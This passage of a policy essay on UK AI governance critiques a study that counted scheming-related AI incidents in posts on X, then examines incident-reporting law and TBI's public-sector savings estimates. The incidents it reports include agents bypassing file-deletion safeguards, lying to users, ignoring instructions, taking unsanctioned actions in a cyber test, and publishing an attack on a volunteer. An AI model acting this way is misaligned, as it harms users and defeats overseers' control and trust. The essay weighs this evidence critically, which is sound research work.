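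Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests, which critics distrust for good reasons. A model may realise that it is in a test and behave differently. Researchers may also set up a scenario that pushes it towards bad behaviour, and then they learn what the model can do but not how often it does it. Databases of real incidents depend heavily on news stories, which tend to miss technical failures that injure no one. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to fill the gap with conversations that users had posted on X, in four steps:

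1. **Collection.** They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline cases. It kept 183,420.
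3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and gave it up to nine points. A post counted if it scored at least five, which required a transcript or screenshot and a behaviour that scheming or something close to it explained better than an ordinary error did. This left 895 posts.
4. **Removing duplicates.** Software grouped posts that described the same event, and the researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. They ended up with 698 separate incidents.

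The 183,420 posts are those that passed a deliberately loose filter, though they are often described as transcripts, including in the paper's abstract. Fewer than one in 200 passed the scoring. The researchers call the resulting 698 cases "scheming-related". "Scheming" would be too strong a word for many of them, because they include cases in which a system disobeyed without hiding anything, or hid something without a clear goal of its own. About three-quarters scored exactly five, a grade that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored seven or more, and none scored nine.

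In the more serious cases, AI agents got round safeguards against deleting files, lied to users, or ignored direct instructions in order to finish a task. In the one incident that scored eight, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The attack was manipulative and harmed a real person, but it was hardly covert. The researchers found no catastrophe, but they see these cases as early signs of what more capable systems might do in a power station or an army.

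The team tested the reliability of Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also rated. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. This suggests that Claude applied the rubric sensibly, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than either expert, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to match. Neither Claude nor the experts could tell for certain whether a screenshot was genuine. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible stories, and they compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Regulators can't verify every Yellow Card report either, but they can spot patterns that deserve investigation.

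### What the rise in reports can prove

The growth in incidents is the most important figure for policy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests all but rule out chance, but they can't identify the cause. There are at least three possibilities: AI systems may have become more likely to misbehave, people may have become more likely to post about it, or people may have been using AI agents more.

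The researchers' reply to the second explanation is fairly strong. If people had only become more interested in scheming, posts about it should have risen as quickly as the incidents. But posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts with credible evidence nearly tripled. Users might still have become better at documenting what they saw, because reading about misbehaving agents taught them what to screenshot, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

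They have no comparable answer to the third. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, and the agents misbehaved at a constant rate, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the models. Complaints about AI are a poor measure of agent use, because many concern chatbots, generated pictures or jobs. The researchers warn that more reports need not mean more incidents. Their data support the claim that users are encountering more of this behaviour, which is a reason for government to prepare, but don't show that a typical model has become more inclined to scheme.

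The count could also be far too low. It covers only what people chose to post on one website, and users can't report scheming they don't notice. Companies hold the missing information, including how many tasks their agents carry out and what their own monitoring catches. If the law required companies to share it, researchers could calculate a rate instead of only counting anecdotes, so CLTR's research is a good argument for its own policy. AISI helped fund that research, so independent replication would be valuable.

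Organisations with full records have provided some confirmation. By August 2026 AISI had published a technical report on an agent that took unsanctioned actions during one of its routine cyber tests, after similar disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praised all three for their openness. These accounts are better evidence than screenshots that the behaviour is real, because the investigators could examine the whole episode. But they depend on voluntary disclosure, and a handful of cases can't establish a trend.

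### The October measures and the cyber bill

The government adopted much of CLTR's language in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a danger to hospitals and utilities, and promised to examine how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre began working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because such incidents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies government usually plans for. The government also extended two pilots in which frontier AI had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in their systems.

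CLTR had asked for better incident reporting in 2024. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* describes CLTR's concern that DSIT could not see failures in public services, bias in foundation models, misuse, or harm from AI companions and therapists. The 2026 plans are narrower because they are tied to cyber security and essential services. They would probably cover an agent that disrupts a water company, but they would not cover a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager. They would also exclude most of the Observatory's 698 cases, in which the victim was usually an individual user.

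The legal vehicle is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that organisations would have to give a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The deadline for the first notice is shorter than the two to 15 days that the EU's AI Act allows, though CLTR's researchers think an emergency team may need information within minutes. Organisations would also have to report some threats to their systems even when the service kept running, which is similar to reporting a near miss.

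Two sets of government amendments come closer to the powers CLTR wanted. The inspection and testing powers in the clause of 19 October resemble CLTR's proposed power to compel information, but they cover only critical suppliers to essential services, whereas CLTR's proposal was for emergencies of any kind. The other set, from August, would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds, or to disable products they had already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers could use this power to have an AI company's model removed from the electricity grid's systems, but not to withdraw it from the general public.

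CLTR plausibly influenced ministers' decisions, though this is unproven. It had published both ideas before ministers acted, and AISI officials knew its work well enough to fund some of it. But by October ministers had also seen AI agents attack government systems abroad, which would have led most governments to act similarly.

The strongest objections concern how ministers would use the powers. Smith complained that the October clause gave them very broad discretion and arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. She also pointed out that the clause could cover the developer of an open-weight model if an energy company or data centre built on it, even though that developer may have no control over what its users do. Martin notes that ministers adapted the August powers from the law used against Huawei's 5G equipment but removed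 some of its safeguards. Ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the customer to discuss it, so the supplier might never see the order and could not easily challenge it.

Secrecy may be necessary for a few days while engineers close a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it is much harder to justify for months. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act need Parliament's approval within a week and expire after 30 days. Similar limits on AI orders would address much of the complaint about discretion without slowing the first response.

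Smith was slightly too pessimistic about the timetable. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. According to Telecompaper, companies will have to wait for the details of the AI measures even if the bill passes, and ministers intend to consult industry on them.

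## The Tony Blair Institute's case for adoption and the Institute for Government's evidence from Whitehall

Like CLTR, Tony Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, called for a state that could examine AI models and step in when they were dangerous. They did so in June 2023, and since then TBI has written more about the money AI could save in public services. Those savings depend on what happens inside government departments, which the IfG studies.

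### Safety and growth in one plan

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) proposed a national AI laboratory called Sentinel. Its researchers would test the most capable models, look for ways to control them and advise a future AI regulator. Companies might share their code voluntarily at first, and an international agreement might later require them to. The laboratory could also help coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The report raised the possibility that highly capable AI agents would prove too dangerous to allow.

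Blair and Hague expected this safety work to help the economy. They thought lighter rules than the EU's and a more expert regulator would attract start-ups and researchers to Britain, and that British firms could sell AI testing and auditing abroad. The Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million, would both promote safe AI and get it into use. Combining these jobs has a drawback, because a team that has to spread AI quickly has less reason to publicise the technology's faults. Blair and Hague wanted the taskforce's head to report directly to the prime minister, and wanted its spending exempt from the usual Treasury tests, which expect officials to know in advance what research will deliver.

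Some of Sentinel's money would come from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which according to Times Higher Education led much of Britain's academic research on AI. Blair and Hague complained that it had not kept the country at the cutting edge, and that government advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT was in the news. They would have closed its AI work but kept its research on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects and systems. Ministers would get more of their advice from leading technology companies. That would bring in people who understood the newest models, but they would work for the companies Sentinel was meant to check.

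The government acted more on the testing proposal than on the others. AISI, which grew out of the taskforce, does much of what Sentinel was supposed to do, though there is still no AI regulator for it to advise. Blair and Hague had also asked for 30,000 specialised chips for public research, ten times as many as the government planned, and a new agency to buy innovative technology. TBI repeated both requests in May 2024, so the government had presumably not met them by then. Blair and Hague also proposed a database where people could report failures of public-sector AI, similar to the incident reporting that CLTR requested a year later.

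### Two routes to £40 billion

TBI's best-known claim is that AI could save the public sector about £40 billion a year. It published two calculations, seven weeks apart, that support very different expectations.

In *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty started from an internal government finding that AI could automate about a third of tasks. Public-sector pay outside local government came to £176.2 billion, and a third of that is about £58 billion a year. They assumed that departments would achieve these gains gradually between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted for inflation, which gave £199.7 billion over five years, or an average of about £40 billion a year. They put the costs at £9.2 billion.

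The report describes the £40 billion as the gain after costs, but that is the gain before costs, and the net gain is £38 billion. This error matters less than the report's initial assumption that if software can do a third of the tasks, the government can save a third of the pay.

The report's example of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, has a similar problem. The Tony Blair Institute and Faculty calculated that making 30% more decisions would clear the backlog of new claims in ten months, for less than £100,000. That figure covers running GPT-4 on the application forms, at about 10p each, but not the staff needed to decide the extra cases. A more ambitious version, which clears the backlog in three months, relies on a 90% productivity gain, supplied by Faculty, from the National Crime Agency, where AI helped analysts sort referrals. Sorting is only the first step in handling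 a disability claim, so the gain may not carry over.

TBI's second calculation, in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), was more careful. It had five steps:

1. GPT-4 rated nearly 20,000 work tasks from O*NET, an American database of more than 900 occupations, and estimated how much time AI could save on each.
2. TBI weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on them and matched the occupations to British employment data. It found that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of staff time.
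3. It then removed 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages, such as nurses, doctors and science teachers, on the assumption that AI would reduce their unpaid overtime and not their numbers. This lowered the saving to a sixth of staff time.
4. The public-sector wage bill was £240 billion, and a sixth of that is about £40 billion. TBI's own figure was £41 billion a year.
5. TBI deducted the cost of better data systems, AI specialists, software and equipment, training and redundancy payments. These came to about £4 billion a year in the first parliament and £7 billion in the second, before settling at about £4 billion. The long-run net saving was therefore £37 billion a year.

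To cut its wage bill by £41 billion, the government would have to employ far fewer people. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that TBI expected about 1.15 million job losses over two decades, with redundancy payments of around £24 billion. TBI's plan let ministers spend the savings on frontline staff, but then the total wage bill would not fall by £41 billion.

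The two estimates look alike in the long run but not in the first five years:

| | May 2024, with Faculty | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the task estimate | Government analysis | GPT-4 ratings, checked on a sample |
| Yearly saving at full use, before costs | £58 billion | £41 billion |
| Average yearly cost in the first five years | £1.8 billion | £4 billion |
| Total net saving after five years | About £190 billion | £15 billion |

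Most of the difference in the last row comes from the assumed speed of the rollout. In July TBI allowed roughly two parliaments for it, and noted that even ordinary government IT projects take nearly four years. A minister who relied on the May report would have expected about twelve times as much money in the first five years as one who relied on the July figures.

### The argument over ChatGPT

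The July paper attracted ridicule because it used an AI model to judge how useful AI would be. In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the method "absurd" and compared it to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. She argued that no amount of prompting could turn GPT-4's output into sound evidence.

TBI replied that it had not simply asked ChatGPT for the results, according to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024). Its researchers had written rules for classifying tasks and tried them on about 200 examples. They compared GPT-4's answers with expert judgements and published studies, and refined the rules before applying them to the full database. TBI's paper described this use of a language model as a form of "wisdom of the crowd", because the model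 had learned from so much human writing. The paper also noted that its predicted savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers were close to those measured in a study of similar office work.

Bender's comparison to a Magic 8 Ball was too harsh, because nobody can adjust one until it agrees with experts. But TBI's checks were limited. The researchers refined their rules on the same 200 tasks they used to test them, so good results there don't show that GPT-4 was right about the other 19,000 or so. Both occupations in TBI's comparison are desk jobs of the kind AI researchers study most, so they provide little evidence about prison officers or benefits staff. The task descriptions were also American.

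Shearer and Davies also objected that TBI had counted the savings "like for like", as if the value of a task passed straight from the worker to the software. They attributed the £40 billion figure to the ChatGPT method, which seems to merge the two papers, but their objection applies to both.

Blair accepted that such predictions have "no definitive precision". The task ratings may now be too low, because they describe AI as it was in 2024. TBI also modelled faster progress and found that the net saving could reach 1.9% of GDP by 2050, compared with 1.3% if the technology stood still. Even with better AI, it would still be difficult to turn the time saved into money.

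### Number 10 and the auditors

TBI and Faculty wanted the next government to run AI adoption from Downing Street. An "AI Mission Control" would combine the scattered technical teams under a chief executive reporting to the prime minister. The chief secretary to the Treasury would take charge of digital policy. AI specialists would earn at least 75% of private-sector pay. By 2030 every citizen would have a digital assistant to find services and fill in forms, and ministers would test policies on a computer model of the country.

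Labour adopted some of TBI's proposals in a weaker form. The Incubator for AI, one of the teams TBI wanted in Number 10, moved into the Government Digital Service, part of DSIT. That gave it a larger organisation to work with but not the prime minister's authority.

The Tony Blair Institute and Faculty also asked the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, to accept that some AI projects will fail. This is reasonable for small pilots, because officials who fear any failure won't try anything new. It is riskier for national programmes, because the auditors are among the few people who could establish whether the promised billions had been saved, and the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in *Measuring Up* that government already evaluates too little.

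In 2026, TBI published further papers on public-service reform and an AI-enabled state, and Blair warned against a "techlash", or public backlash against technology. By then there was better evidence about the civil servants who had started using AI.

### What civil servants report

In autumn 2025 the annual Civil Service People Survey included questions about AI for the first time, and 343,961 officials in 102 organisations took part. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents said using AI for their work saved them at least an hour a week. The figure was 57% at DSIT and at least 50% at the Treasury. It was 22% at both HMRC (the tax authority) and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the lowest among major departments, and 6.5% at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service.

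These figures are far below TBI's estimate of a fifth of staff time. If 27% of officials saved exactly one hour in a 37-hour week and everyone else saved nothing, the total would be less than 1% of working time. The true figure is probably higher, because an hour was the minimum and some people will have saved much more. TBI's estimate also assumed that the whole public sector made full use of AI, including sensors and robots, which no department had done by 2025. The survey therefore doesn't refute TBI's estimate of what is possible, but it suggests that departments were still far from achieving it.

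The DWP result is the most awkward for TBI. In 2024 Blair told the BBC that AI could automate 40% of the department's tasks, based on TBI's work with an AI company. Yet DWP staff were less than half as likely as DSIT staff to report saving an hour. Policy officials spend much of their day reading and drafting, which chatbots do well, but benefits caseworkers may need software that connects to the department's records.

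The survey could also miss automation that runs in the background. Since 2017 a DWP team has automated repetitive jobs such as compiling evidence bundles, and by 2024 it had saved more than 2 million working hours and £54 million, according to the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty. These savings are substantial but small compared with £40 billion a year.

The UK government reported a more encouraging result from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it said saved users an average of 26 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting and summarising emails. That is about 6% of a working day, or nearly a third of what TBI thought possible across the public sector. Trial users may not be typical, though, and most respondents to the People Survey did not report saving an hour or more a week.

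### From minutes to money

If an official saves those 26 minutes, her salary stays the same and the department also pays for Copilot, so its costs rise slightly. About 17 officials must each save 26 minutes to free one full working day. The department can then do without one post, but only if the 17 do similar work, a manager reorganises it, and someone leaves or takes redundancy. If they work in 17 different teams, each team has a little more time.

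Officials might still use that time to answer letters sooner, clear a backlog or go home on time, or they might spend it checking the AI's work for mistakes. None of these reduces the wage bill, but faster replies and smaller backlogs improve the service, and a government could reasonably prefer them to cuts. The Institute for Government observed that the civil service hoped for "quick wins" from AI efficiency savings while money was tight. But small amounts of time saved across thousands of people are unlikely to free up money quickly.

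Private companies are also unlikely to turn all the time they save into job cuts. In the most likely scenario in the Tony Blair Institute's (TBI's) *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), firms turn only a quarter of it into job cuts and use the rest to produce more or develop new products. If government did the same, about £10 billion of the £41 billion would come off the wage bill, and running the AI would cost about £4 billion of that. TBI's estimated savings depend on ministers choosing deeper cuts than a growing company would. They could do so, but they would have to make that choice openly.

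### How officials might lose their expertise

The Institute for Government also wants the civil service to use AI, but it wants officials to use much of the time saved to improve policy advice. Its *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from early 2025, describes tools officials already had. Redbox summarised documents for more than 1,000 users, Consult grouped responses to public consultations, and Parlex helped teams plan how to get a bill through Parliament. Language models were particularly useful for gathering existing evidence, drafting advice and suggesting options.

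AI models were less useful where the important knowledge isn't written down. A model can summarise research on hospital efficiency, but it may lack information about which targets managers are gaming or how nurses will react to a new one. The Institute for Government also warned that models invent facts, tend towards standard answers, and can favour one political value over another without making this clear. An official who accepts a draft with this bias may give a minister advice based on principles the minister rejects. Ministers can also use chatbots, and may arrive at meetings attached to a superficial argument they got from one minutes earlier.

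The IfG therefore expects officials to add the knowledge of the front line, good contacts and judgement that the model lacks. But junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by collecting evidence and writing first drafts, the tasks AI does best. If they stop doing this, they may never learn enough to notice when the AI is wrong. Jordan Urban, a researcher at the institute, gave the profession a similar warning in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*.

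The Institute for Government suggested two remedies. Departments could reserve some basic tasks for junior staff, which is easy to arrange but gives up part of the time saving. Or they could train people differently, through something like an apprenticeship with senior officials or a first job in a frontline service. The institute favoured starting with reserved tasks while testing the alternatives. It based its case on reasoning about how people learn and did not measure any loss of skill. Both remedies take staff time, and TBI's main cost headings cover training but not the time senior officials would spend teaching. A department that cut its junior posts to make the savings could be short of experienced advisers ten years later.

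The Institute for Government (IfG) concluded in 2020 that technology would change most government jobs without abolishing them, with call-centre, administrative and junior staff most at risk. The Tony Blair Institute was similarly calm about the wider economy in November 2024. It expected AI to displace between one and three million British jobs eventually, but no more than 275,000 in any year, and thought new work would absorb most of the people affected. It left human-level AI, which was "still thought to be some decades away", out of that forecast. That assumption looks much less safe two years later. In December 2026 the IfG published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, addressed to Burnham's government.
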